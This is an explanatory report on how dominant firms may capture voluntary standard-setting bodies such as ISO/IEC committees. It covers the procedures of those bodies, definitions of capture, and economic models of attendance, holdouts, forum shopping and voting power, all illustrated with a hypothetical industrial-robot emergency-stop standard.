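# Regulatory capture of voluntary standard-setting bodies by dominant firms

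## What standards bodies do, and what it means to capture one

A voluntary standard-setting body, or standards body, is an organisation in which interested parties write and approve technical or safety standards. These parties include manufacturers, their customers, testing laboratories, government departments and sometimes consumer groups or trade unions. A voluntary standard is a published specification that no one is legally required to follow unless a law, contract or court requires it. Such standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the safety requirements for industrial robots.

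Standards bodies need industry to take part in their work. Berman's *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017) attributes industry's growing role in international rule-writing to a gap in expertise, because products change faster than officials can follow and most of the people who understand them work for the firms that sell them. This dependence also creates the risk of capture. In this report, capture means that a regulated industry or firm has, through its own actions, caused a lasting shift of rules away from the public interest and towards its own interests.

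### From proposal to revision

Procedures differ between bodies, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* reduces them to six stages, beginning with a proposal. The fullest public account of the stages is the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which sets out the common procedure of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both are national standards organisations, one for each country. Suppose a robot manufacturer wants an international standard for the emergency stop on robots that work beside people.

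The manufacturer has to persuade a national body, a committee, or an outside organisation in formal liaison with the committee to file the proposal, because it cannot file one itself. Whoever proposes the work also nominates a project leader and tries to supply a first draft, so the discussion usually starts from the proposer's text. The committee's participating members then have twelve weeks to vote. The proposal passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, promise to send experts. A vote against counts only if the member states a reason.

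A working group of those experts writes the draft. National bodies appoint them, but they act in a personal capacity. When the group agrees on a text, it goes to the whole committee for eight to sixteen weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment. The draft moves on once there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest. Consensus does not require unanimity, and the chair judges whether it exists.

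The draft then goes to a twelve-week ballot open to all national bodies, including those that took no part in the committee. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty bodies vote, twenty of them participating members, the draft needs fourteen of those twenty votes and fails if eight of the thirty bodies vote no. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted. If the committee then makes technical changes, a final six-week ballot follows under the same thresholds.

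Public comment enters this process through the national bodies, which must consider the relevant interests in their own countries. The route is more direct in the United States, where the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards. ANSI requires them to announce each draft for public comment, tell all objectors in writing how their objections were handled, and present unresolved objections to the voting members, who may then change their votes (ANSI, 2025).

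Appeals differ in the same way. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, only a national body can appeal, within eight weeks, on the ground that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. Work on the draft continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot. ANSI allows procedural appeals from anyone with a direct and material interest who is harmed by the decision, though the appellant has to prove the harm. A union of factory workers could therefore appeal in its own name against an American robot standard, but it would have to persuade its national body to appeal against an international one.

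A published standard's first edition can stand for at most five years before the committee reviews it and decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Each confirmation can extend it by as many as twelve years, so a badly slanted clause could last seventeen years with a single confirmation.

The rules described so far are formal rules, meaning a body's written statutes, voting rules and procedures. The political economist Elinor Ostrom distinguished these from rules-in-use, the rules participants actually follow, whether written or not. The ISO/IEC text on consensus shows how far the two can differ. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as "concerned" and whether an objection comes from an important part of them. It must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection but need not succeed. Two chairs could apply the text faithfully and still treat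 the same objection from a consumer group quite differently. Chairs' habits in settling such cases are rules-in-use that the directives don't record.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

The robot standard is voluntary when it is published. It gains force later, mostly through the actions of people who had no part in writing it.

The plainest route is citation in law. A legislature or agency refers to the standard in a regulation, and what was advice becomes a duty. European law has a softer version, the harmonised standard, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A manufacturer that follows one enjoys a presumption of conformity: the authorities take it to have met the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. It may choose another way of complying, but then it must make the case for that way itself, which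 costs time and money. (The standards now in preparation for the EU AI Act belong to this type.)

Contracts can have a similar effect without any statute. A public buyer can write the standard into a tender, and an insurer can make cover or a lower premium conditional on compliance. In court, a standard can serve as evidence of reasonable care. If the robot injures a worker, the worker's lawyer will point to any departure from the standard, and the manufacturer will point to its compliance. Compliance does not usually settle whether the manufacturer was negligent, but it helps the defence, and complying with a lax standard costs the manufacturer little.

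International standards have an even wider reach. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives them a special status, and ISO/IEC members may republish them as national standards. In a case Berman describes, drug regulators and the associations of patent-holding drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan formed a network, the International Conference on Harmonization, to agree on requirements for approving new medicines. Regulators later applied those requirements to generic copies as well, although experts, on Berman's account, thought this unnecessary. The generic manufacturers bore the cost, but they were not represented when the network wrote the rules. A firm that can shape a standard may therefore gain much more than the word "voluntary" suggests.

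### Compatibility and safety

The harm a slanted standard can do depends partly on its type. A compatibility standard makes products work together, such as a plug and a socket. Every firm in the market gains from having a single design, but firms may fight bitterly over which one to choose, because the winner may hold patents on it. ISO and IEC permit patented technology in a standard, though they normally require the holder to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. But the likely losers are rival firms, which can often send their own engineers to object.

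Safety standards divide costs and benefits differently. The manufacturer pays for a faster emergency stop, while most of the benefit goes to workers who have never heard of the committee. The firms on the committee may all want a cheaper requirement, and then competition among them does nothing to protect the people at risk. Many standards have both aspects, so the difference is one of degree.

ANSI recognises the difference in its criteria for balance, the requirement that no single category of interest, such as producers or users, should dominate the group that approves a standard. For safety standards, the traditional limit on any one category is a third of the members. For other standards, no category may have a majority. On a committee of twelve, that means at most four producers for the robot's emergency stop and at most six for its plug. A developer whose committee exceeds these limits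 only has to seek more members, and nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) finds no generally accepted definition of balance and wide variation in practice across standards bodies.

### What capture means

The modern idea of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that regulation "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His typical example was a rule that keeps competitors out. In a 2006 literature review, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense of the term, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one that covers any influence of special interests on state action.

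Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give a stricter definition. They define capture as the result or process by which regulation is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A single bad decision therefore does not qualify, nor does a rule that merely benefited industry. Under this definition, firms can capture a rule by making it too strict for newcomers, as Stigler thought, or by weakening it until it costs them little, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The drug requirements that burdened generic manufacturers would be an example of the first kind, if they were capture at all, and a rule allowing a needlessly slow emergency stop would be an example of the second.

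Influence is much broader than capture. It includes any effect a participant has on a rule, whether it serves or harms the rule's purpose. An engineer who persuades a committee to drop an unworkable test, for example, uses influence to improve the standard. Researchers who measure only who got their way cannot distinguish this from capture. Daniel Carpenter points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that a correlation between industry's wishes and a regulator's decisions may reflect ordinary representation, or a real overlap between what industry wants and what the public needs. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach raises the same problem with Susan Webb Yackee's study of rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation. Yackee inferred capture from business's sustained, disproportionate involvement and consistent influence, but Wallach argues that business might have won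 the arguments on their merits.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the net benefit of regulation but still leave the public better off than with none. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a wholly new policy and agency. If a sound robot standard would give the public 100 more units of benefit than no standard, a version that firms had diluted to 60 would be weakly captured. A version that kept safer designs off the market and left the public 10 units worse off than with no standard would be strongly captured. The distinction depends only on the result for the public, so a rule written entirely to benefit industry can still be weakly captured.

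Whether capture is strong or weak affects the choice of remedy. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture* (2012), notes that a diagnosis of strong capture invites abolishing the institution, while weak capture calls for repairing it. He is very sceptical of reforms that assume strong capture. Carpenter and Moss expect some weak capture to be fairly common.

Comparing a voluntary standard with "no regulation" needs more care, because the alternative may have been a law. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railway regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision, while the supervision itself was "almost entirely nominal". A standard can be useful to an industry in the same way. Suppose a diluted standard is worth 60 to the public. That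 is a gain of 60 compared with having no rule, but a loss of 30 if the legislature dropped a rule worth 90 because of the standard.

### When industry belongs by design

Stigler and his successors had in mind public agencies, where officials and firms are separate. In a standards body, the firms are members, and the rules entitle them to draft, comment and vote. Their presence and influence therefore do not prove capture. Capture depends on whether they used their position to shut out other interests or to move the standard away from its purpose.

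That purpose can be hard to identify. An agency has a statute to measure its conduct against, whereas a private committee has a scope that its parent organisation approved, some general principles, and perhaps a request from a government. If a law later relies on the standard, that law's aims give a better measure, though the committee may never have adopted them.

The means of capture also change. A firm has no need to bribe an official if its own engineer writes the standard. Berman identifies two routes that are usually legal. Information capture happens when rule-writers depend on industry for their facts and get a one-sided account. Representational capture happens when they hear mainly from one kind of interest. At the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes international food standards, industry and public-interest groups can obtain observer status on the same terms, but industry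 groups vastly outnumber the others. Berman adds that national laws restrain capture to some extent, while international bodies face few such limits.

### A test, and the objection to it

What would it take to show that a standard had been captured? Carpenter and Moss derive three requirements from their definition:

- a model of the public interest, stated openly enough that others can contest it and show it to be wrong;
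- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry that were effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In the robot case, an investigator might first identify the stopping time at which further reductions in injury no longer justify their cost. The investigator would then show that successive drafts moved towards a slower stop without new safety evidence. Finally, the investigator would look for evidence that manufacturers pushed for the slower figure, knew what it meant for workers, and plausibly caused the change. A memo complaining about the price of brakes would show only a motive.

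Familiar stories of capture often fail at one of these points. Capture theorists, especially the economist Thomas Hazlett, treated the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting as a prime example. In Hazlett's account, the existing stations welcomed the limit because it shut out competitors. Wallach reports that David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found that radio engineers, set manufacturers and amateurs had opposed expansion, while the broadcasters were split and included some of its strongest supporters. Christopher Carrigan reached a similar conclusion about the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Some of its staff had taken bribes and gifts, but this corruption did not explain the agency's preference for energy production, which followed a broad public consensus.

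One objection to this definition is that it is too hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss say the case closest to full proof is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market until its abolition, but concede that even there evidence of the industry's intent and action remains elusive. Wallach takes this as an admission that probably no case meets the definition without controversy, chiefly because people disagree about the public interest. Engstrom argues that every claim of capture depends on what the rule would have looked like without capture, and that almost any policy can be defended as serving the public interest. Judge Richard Posner has suggested retiring the term.

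Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but reply that false diagnoses are currently the more common error. That is a reasonable defence against loose accusations, but it is less reassuring where safety is at stake, because a missed case may lead to deaths. The objection that the standard misses cases applies mainly when the test is used as an all-or-nothing verdict. Someone who has documented a shift and its beneficiaries, but not what the firms intended, has still learned something worth acting on and can call it influence with a harmful result. A declared safety purpose also narrows the dispute about the public interest, though people will still disagree about how much safety is worth paying for.

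Intent is the hardest thing to establish in a standards body, partly because of the bodies' own rules. ANSI entitles interested parties to learn each voting member's name, affiliation and interest category, but it is harder to learn what the members argued. ISO/IEC bar journalists from all meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on the positions that others took, and committee managers must destroy any recording once the members have approved the minutes. There are decent reasons for these rules, since engineers speak more freely in private. But they mean that an outsider can often find out who sat on a committee and what it decided, and very little about its reasons.

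## Theory: why large firms can win in a body open to everyone

Committee records seldom show why a draft changed, so economists instead assume that each firm pursues its own profit under a body's rules and work out which standard should result. None of the models below requires bribery or rule-breaking, and in most of them the large firm tends to get its way even though anyone may attend.

### Who turns up

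In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. He assumed that they are self-interested and that all of them benefit from the result whether or not they contribute. Each person then compares everything they would have to contribute with only their own share of the gain. In a small group, one member's share may be big enough to make contributing worthwhile. In a large group it almost never is, so members rarely contribute unless someone compels them to or rewards those who do.

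In the industrial robot example, suppose a slower emergency stop would save five manufacturers $10 million a year each, while the extra injuries would cost a million workers an average of $100 each. The workers would lose $100 million and the manufacturers would gain $50 million, so society would be worse off. But taking part in a committee costs money. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) cites an estimate that a medium to large company that merely uses standards spends about $50,000 a year on each body it joins. Each manufacturer would recover that sum 200 times over, while no worker would spend $50,000 to save $100. A union could pool the workers' money, but it would face Olson's problem when it asked them to contribute.

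Stigler (1971) applied Olson's reasoning to regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), he concluded from it that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than scattered, poorly informed consumers. The same reasoning applies to large and small producers. A firm with half the market receives about half the industry's gain from a favourable clause, so it may pay for an engineer on the committee even if nobody else contributes. Its smaller competitors can leave the work to it. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small, but in a standards body the firm that does the work also gets to draft the text.

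The theory predicts that committees will tend to contain too many firms with a strong stake in the outcome and too few of the people who bear the cost. Stigler stated the claim more boldly, and a later essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the five main weaknesses of his article.

Small firms do join standards bodies, but this need not contradict Olson, because they may join only to learn from the other members. *Membership, governance, and lobbying in standard-setting organizations* (Fiedler, Larrain and Prüfer, 2023) models firms with patents, which can join either to learn or to get their technology into the standard, which takes costly effort. When that cost is moderate, the largest firms join, and so do the smallest, because they have the most to learn, while middle-sized firms stay out. When it is higher, only the very large join. The small firms in this model never try to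 shape the standard, so a long and varied membership list is weak evidence of who has influence.

### Holding out in committee

Large firms also disagree with each other and with the smaller ones. Farrell and Simcoe model a committee in which two firms sponsor rival designs, and each knows the quality of only its own design. Consensus rules let either firm delay agreement. The firms cannot merge their designs or pay each other to give way, and neither earns anything until there is a standard. The result is a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both firms and the one that holds out longer wins.

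Once a firm concedes, the winner receives a share W of the value of the chosen design and the loser receives a smaller share L. The winner's share is larger because it may own patents on the design or have a head start in making it. A firm that knew its rival's quality would concede if

L × rival's quality > W × own quality,

which means that the rival's design must be more than W/L times as good. If the winner takes 30% and the loser 20%, the ratio is 1.5. A firm whose design is worth 100 earns 30 by winning. If it concedes to a design worth 140 it earns only 28, so it would rather hold out for the worse design. It would concede to one worth 160, which would earn it 32.

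In the model, each firm infers the quality of its rival's design from how long the rival has held out. It compares what it would lose by waiting a little longer with what it would gain if the rival gave way, multiplied by the chance that the rival is about to do so. A firm with a better design gains more from winning, so it waits longer. When the two firms are otherwise alike and follow the same strategy, the one with the worse design always drops out first.

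So the basic model favours quality over size, but at the price of delay. Farrell and Simcoe show that a firm with a design of quality q plans to wait for a time

t(q) = (v/r) × log(μ/K(q)).

Here v is the vested interest, (W − L)/L, and r is the yearly rate at which the firms discount future income. The average quality of all possible designs is μ, and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by designs better than q. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, v is 0.5 and r is 10%. A firm with a design of quality 50 then plans to wait about 1.4 years, and one with a design of quality 80 about 5.1 years. Halving the vested interest halves both figures. (Simcoe has found slower decisions where vested interests seem stronger, in a test on Internet standards.)

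Large firms can have an advantage when the two sides differ in something besides quality, because the side more willing to wait wins the contest. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that factors other than quality affect this willingness, and they cite Katz and Shapiro's earlier argument that small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard at all. If so, the contest may favour large firms' proposals.

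*Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt 2005) models contests between unequal players, in which all that matters to each player is the size of the prize divided by the cost of each period of delay. For example, a start-up might gain $12 million from winning and lose $2 million for every month that its product waits for a standard. An established rival might gain $10 million and lose only $250,000 a month, because it still has income from existing sales. Even if each were sure of winning, the start-up would wait at most six months and the established firm forty, although the start-up has the larger prize and may have the better design. A larger prize also lets a firm wait longer. If monthly costs are equal, a firm defending $100 million of patent income can outwait one that hopes to gain $10 million.

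A firm's reputation for strength can make its rivals concede almost immediately. Players in Myatt's model don't know how much their rivals value the prize, only how likely different valuations are. He rules out empty threats to fight forever, for example by imposing a distant deadline. As that deadline moves further away, the player that looks weaker gives up almost at once, even if it values the prize more. Applied to technical standards, this means rivals concede immediately to whichever sponsor looks stronger, even when its standard is the worse choice. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM may once have had this sort of position in computing, and AT&T in American telecommunications.

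Instant surrender is an extreme case, as Myatt's calculations show. In one of them, the prize is worth 1 on average to the stronger player and two-thirds to the weaker player, and each unit of delay reduces a player's payoff by 1. With a deadline of ten units, a weaker player with a typical valuation has a 15% chance of winning, although it has a 37% chance of valuing the prize more than its opponent does. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, again finds that small differences in perceived strength lead to a quick concession, and adds that uncertainty about a player tends to make that player stronger. Quick concessions make capture hard to identify, because a committee that quickly agrees on a dominant firm's draft may have recognised the best proposal, or its members may have thought resistance was not worthwhile.

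Farrell and Simcoe also consider a committee with a neutral member who can end the contest. This member doesn't know which design is better and can only decide when to stop waiting and choose at random. By the time the neutral member steps in, the firms with weak designs have already conceded, because they prefer a share of a rival's better design to a chance of winning with their own. The random choice is therefore between two good designs, and it avoids further delay. The stronger the vested interests, the earlier the neutral member should act. In practice, a government agency with a deadline, a large customer, or a neutral participant whose vote decides the ballot could fill this role.

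A random choice would give a small firm an even chance, but only if the firm can wait that long. The neutral member must also be impartial, but Farrell and Simcoe note that the user, consumer and general-interest categories in a balanced committee may have interests of their own.

These results carry over only partly to safety standards, because Farrell and Simcoe assume that both firms prefer either proposal to having no standard. That is plausible for a plug, but a manufacturer facing a costly requirement for a faster emergency stop may prefer no standard, in which case every month of delay saves it money. A workers' representative cannot outlast an opponent that profits from waiting. A deadline may help, provided the regulator is ready to write the rule itself if the committee fails.

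### Choosing a friendly body

A sponsor can also take its proposal to a different body. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a game with three steps. The sponsor first chooses among bodies that differ in their sympathy for sponsors. The chosen body then studies the technology and decides whether to endorse it, perhaps after demanding concessions such as cheaper patent licences. Finally, users decide whether to adopt the technology, relying on the endorsement because they cannot fully judge its quality themselves. A tough body endorses less often, but its approval persuades more users.

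Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model in a simple form. Users gain a + b + c from adopting a technology, where a is its known appeal, b is the hidden quality that only the body discovers, and c is the value of any concessions. The body endorses the technology if

a + b + c + απ ≥ 0,

where π is the sponsor's profit and α is the weight that the body gives to it. A higher α means a friendlier body. Users know how friendly the body is and discount its endorsement accordingly.

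Suppose that b is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, adoption earns the sponsor 4, and there are no concessions. A design with a known appeal of −2 is slightly worse than what users already have. A body that cares only about users endorses it if b is at least 2, which happens 40% of the time. A body that gives the sponsor's profit twice the weight of the users' gain endorses it 80% of the time, and users are still just willing to trust the endorsement. They would ignore an endorsement from a body that favored the sponsor any more. The sponsor of a design with an appeal of −6 cannot use the same body, because users would not trust its endorsement. It has to use one that weighs profit and users' gain equally, and the chance of endorsement falls to 40%.

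The model predicts that sponsors of appealing technologies concede less to users and choose bodies that are friendlier to sponsors. A technology is more appealing when its competition is weak, so a dominant firm with few rivals should find it easiest to choose a friendly body. Bodies that want its business have a reason to be friendly. Chiao and colleagues' data on bodies' patent rules largely fit the theory. The pattern may break down when there are only a few bodies to choose from. A user-friendly body may then ask for little to attract strong technologies, while a sponsor-friendly one has to demand large concessions to make weak technologies acceptable.

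Standards bodies can compete for sponsors by being lenient only up to a point, since an endorsement that nobody trusts is worth nothing to the sponsor. In *Certifying New Technologies*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) find that in a setting where no news about quality arrives later, a body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. This protects the people who decide whether to adopt the technology. But when a factory owner buys an industrial robot, the person it may injure is an employee. If the owner accepts a lax standard, the sponsor loses nothing by choosing a lax body, because the employee has no say in the purchase.

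### When only insiders understand the rule

Olson's workers stay away because attending costs each of them more than they would gain. Even if a government paid their fares, they might be unable to tell whether a proposed brake test was sound.

Karthik Ramanna, a business-school professor, examined this difficulty in his 2015 book *Political Standards*, mainly through the history of American accounting rules. In what he calls thin political markets, people gain the knowledge needed to write the rules largely by working in the business that the rules govern. They have a large stake in the outcome, while the general public has little reason to follow the subject and no one to explain it. The rule-makers then depend on these experts and meet hardly any informed opposition. Ramanna predicts that rules in these areas will drift towards the insiders' interests without scandal, and often without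 public notice.

This claim is stronger than the claim that producers are better organised. Where the experts all work for the regulated firms, public comment changes little, because outsiders can send comments but cannot easily find the weak point in a technical clause. Money helps outsiders only if it can buy independent expertise, which may take years to build.

The risk of capture is greatest when every informed participant gains from the same error in a standard. When their interests differ, some of them may object. A company that makes fast brakes, for example, has the knowledge and the motive to criticise a standard that permits a slow emergency stop, and insurers may employ engineers who can do the same.

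### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm may also want a strict rule, rather than a lenient one or its own design. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy, which they called raising rivals' costs. A firm can profit from a measure that makes its own products more expensive if the measure hurts its competitors more.

Suppose a standard requires tests and paperwork that cost every firm $20 million a year, however much it sells. That is 0.2% of revenue for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% for one with $50 million, which will probably leave the market. If four firms of that size leave and their customers move to the large firm, it gains $200 million in sales. At a profit margin of 20%, those sales bring in $40 million, twice what the large firm pays to comply. This result depends on the cost being fixed. A requirement that added 2% to the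 cost of each unit would burden large and small firms much more evenly.

Rules with this effect may still be good rules. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), points to the requirement that American drug companies prove new medicines safe and effective. Large, established companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. He also says that the costs of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to exit. A large firm's support for a strict standard therefore doesn't show that the standard is bad, and a small firm's complaint doesn't show it either. What matters is whether a cheaper test would have protected the public as well. (The same sum applies to the AI standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan.)

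Fiedler and colleagues find a less obvious version of the strategy, in which the dominant firm argues for wider participation. They distinguish firms that own patented technology from the manufacturers that put it into products. If a body's rules give more small manufacturers a say, the patent owners must lower their fees to win agreement, and the largest manufacturers save the most. Owners of the best technology may also welcome these rules, because lower fees discourage owners of weaker technology from joining.

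In a model by Fiedler and colleagues, giving manufacturers more control at first benefits the industry and consumers, then harms both once patent owners lose the incentive to contribute. That conclusion favors companies that depend on patent fees. The researchers disclose funding from one such company, Qualcomm, and state that it did not affect their results.

### Four votes out of twelve

After all this, a proposal still has to pass a ballot. For example, a committee might have twelve seats and need eight votes, or two-thirds, to approve a standard. One firm might control four seats through affiliates and consultants who always vote together, while eight independent members hold the rest.

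The eight independents can vote in 256 ways. The firm's bloc is decisive when its four votes change the outcome, which requires four, five, six or seven independents to vote yes. This happens in 70 + 56 + 28 + 8 = 162 combinations, or 63%. An independent member is decisive only when exactly seven of the other votes are yes. There are 35 ways for the bloc and three of the other seven independents to vote yes, and one way for the bloc to vote no and all seven to vote yes. The total is 36 of 256, or 14%.

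The firm has four times the votes of an independent member and is decisive four and a half times as often. A proposal the firm supports passes in 163 of the 256 possible combinations of the independents' votes, while one it opposes passes only if all eight independents vote for it.

The percentages assume that each independent member votes as if tossing a coin and that nobody abstains. Real members respond to the same evidence and to each other. If the independents usually agree, the firm matters less than the figures suggest, and if they usually split evenly, it matters more. The example also assumes that the body counts the four seats as four separate voters. A body could prevent this by allowing each company one vote and treating affiliates and paid consultants as part of the company, provided it knew who was paying whom.

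A balance rule may not stop one firm from holding a large share of a committee's seats. On a twelve-member safety committee, ANSI's limit allows one interest category four seats, and a single producer could hold all four. If the producer's consultants fill some of those seats as general-interest members, the producer category has room for other producers too.

Small changes in procedure alter the result. Farrell and Simcoe describe the rule at OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, where two-thirds of the members could approve a proposal if no more than a quarter objected. Four objections out of twelve would defeat a proposal, so the firm could block anything with its four seats. Yet the number of voting combinations in which it decides the outcome would fall from 162 to 93, because proposals would now need nine votes and more would fail even with the firm's support. That number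 understates the value of the veto to a firm that only wants to prevent a stricter standard.

### When influence improves the rule

Some models are more favourable to industry influence. In Farrell and Simcoe's basic result, for example, firms' self-interested stubbornness reveals which design is better. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, models capture directly, as a shift in a policymaking official's preferences caused by the industry's costly actions. Some of those actions only win the official over, while others also produce information that reduces uncertainty about the right policy.

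An industry that cannot influence a decision will not pay for research to inform it. An official who is immune to capture may therefore have to decide without knowing the facts. Suppose the public would lose 30 units of benefit if the official did not know how robots injure people. Manufacturers would pay for tests to find out, but only if they could also shift the rule towards their own interests, which would lose the public 10 units. The public would then be 20 units better off with an official who can be influenced.

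In Tai's model, the best official is open to the kind of influence that brings information, but is initially more opposed to the industry than the appointing authority is. The industry's influence then moves the official away from a position that was too strict. Tai illustrates the argument by comparing two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

This is a serious objection to keeping industry out, and it fits the dependence on industry expertise that Berman described. But the argument depends on someone outside the industry choosing the official. In a standards body, the interested parties may choose the chair or supply the project leader, and then nobody ensures that the person chosen starts out sceptical. The argument also fails where firms can win the committee over without producing information, or can select which test results to share. An authority that relies on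 a standard could restore part of Tai's arrangement by appointing a sceptical reviewer and requiring the firms to publish their tests.

### How far the models reach

The models show that capture is possible even under fair and open procedures. In them, capture is more likely with concentrated stakes, unequal costs of delay, a choice of forums, scarce expertise, high fixed costs and blocs of votes, and admitting everyone does not by itself remove any of these conditions.

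These models cannot establish that any particular standard was captured. Nobody outside a firm observes how much it truly values a design, and often nobody observes the quality of the design that lost. A large firm's success is consistent with Myatt's account of weaker rivals giving up, but also with large firms with large research budgets producing better designs. Not all of the models measure the public interest, either. Farrell and Simcoe judge performance by the participants' expected payoffs, and they point out that people outside the committee may want different things. High licence fees, for example, benefit both sponsors but not the users who pay them.

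These explanations predict different things, so they can help researchers decide which evidence to collect. If the cost of attendance keeps consumer groups away, paying their expenses should change the draft standards. If Ramanna is right about expertise, paying expenses will change little until the groups can also hire engineers. A firm trying to raise its rivals' costs should defend expensive fixed requirements even when a cheaper test works as well, whereas a firm seeking a lax standard should oppose both.

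## How insiders shape written rules and the rules actually followed

The models in the last section predict who wins when a body's rules are fixed. But members write, interpret and sometimes ignore those rules. A firm that can shape the procedure may not need to outlast its rivals or assemble a bloc of votes.

Elinor Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions deals with this earlier stage. *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Ostrom, 2011) distinguishes frameworks from theories. A framework lists what an investigator must examine, while a theory assumes that some of these things matter more than others and predicts a result. Her framework therefore cannot predict that a large firm will win, but investigators can use it to decide where to look for the reasons if one does.

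Ostrom's unit of analysis is the "action situation", any setting, such as a committee meeting, in which people deal with each other, whether they trade, solve problems or "dominate one another, or fight". Ostrom places these situations on three levels. At the operational level, manufacturers build robots and decide whether to follow the standard. At the collective-choice level, a committee writes the standard. At the constitutional level, somebody decides who may sit on the committee and how it votes. People often change level without noticing. When a boss suggests a new way of doing a job and the employee agrees, Ostrom says, they have stopped following a rule and started making one. A committee chair who proposes skipping the minor comments to save time also moves from following rules to making them.

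Ostrom defines a rule as a shared understanding, backed by enforcement, of what people must, may or must not do. The working rules, or rules-in-use, are the ones participants would cite to justify their conduct to each other. She sorts these rules into seven kinds by the part of the situation each affects.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | A question to ask about a fishery or forest |
|---|---|---|
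| Scope | Which outcomes the participants can affect | Which areas or trees are off limits? |
| Boundary | Who may enter or leave, and on what terms | Does a newcomer have to pay a fee? |
| Position | Which roles exist and how people obtain them | How does a member become chair or guard? |
| Choice | What the holder of each role must, may or must not do | Which nets may fishers use? |
| Information | What people know, and what they must publish or keep secret | Who knows how much each user takes? |
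| Aggregation | How much control each person has over a decision | Does cutting a tree need others' agreement? |
| Payoff | What costs, rewards and penalties follow | How large are the penalties, and who imposes them? |

### Before anyone discusses the number

An invented example illustrates how the seven rules work. Suppose the first draft of the robot standard contains a clause copied from an older national standard: "When a person presses the emergency stop, every moving part shall come to rest within 0.2 seconds." The events that follow show what written rules allow, not what any real committee has done.

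A scope rule first narrows the clause from "every moving part" to "the arm". The proposal has to define the project's scope, which the committee approves when it votes to start work. The proposer has limited the project to robot arms, arguing that another standard could cover the grippers and blades that customers attach to them. No such standard exists, and nobody is obliged to write one. When a safety group later comments that a gripper can crush a finger after the arm has stopped, the committee rejects the comment as out of scope without having to dispute it. Dividing a subject between committees is often sensible, since experts on arms may know little about grippers, but here it also lets the manufacturers avoid a cost and settles the question before later members join.

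Boundary rules let a national body appoint a union's safety engineer as readily as a manufacturer's, but somebody has to pay for the body's fees, the fares and the engineer's time. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) reports that Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 standards bodies in 2003, and that IBM reportedly spent $500 million on standards work in 2005. Even firms with products at stake often stay away. The paper cites a study of an early Ethernet standard in which only 71 of the 245 firms that implemented the standard sent anyone to the technical meetings. In the robot case, the union can afford the first meeting, in Frankfurt, but not the next three, in Osaka, Chicago and Seoul. Video calls would save the fares but not the working days. The committee has therefore lost the person most likely to defend the clause, though the clause has not changed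 again.

The group also needs a convenor to run its meetings and an editor to maintain the draft. The rules for filling these positions rarely favour any firm openly, but the jobs take a lot of time and tend to go to people whose employers will spare them. Here the editor works for the manufacturer behind the proposal. Several members have said that the heaviest arms cannot stop in 0.2 seconds. She could write an exception for heavy arms, but instead she changes "shall" to "should" for all arms, which is the wording her employer prefers. In ISO's drafting conventions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. She may believe that the change reflects the discussion. It stays in the text unless a member notices it in a long draft and asks for "shall" back.

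### Drafting and agreeing

Choice rules set out what members may do at each stage, such as proposing text or commenting on a draft. In the example, they don't stop members from drafting text elsewhere. Between sessions, three manufacturers meet at their trade association and agree on a paragraph that replaces 0.2 seconds with 0.5. The other members may amend it, but they first see it on the morning of the session and have no figures to support an alternative.

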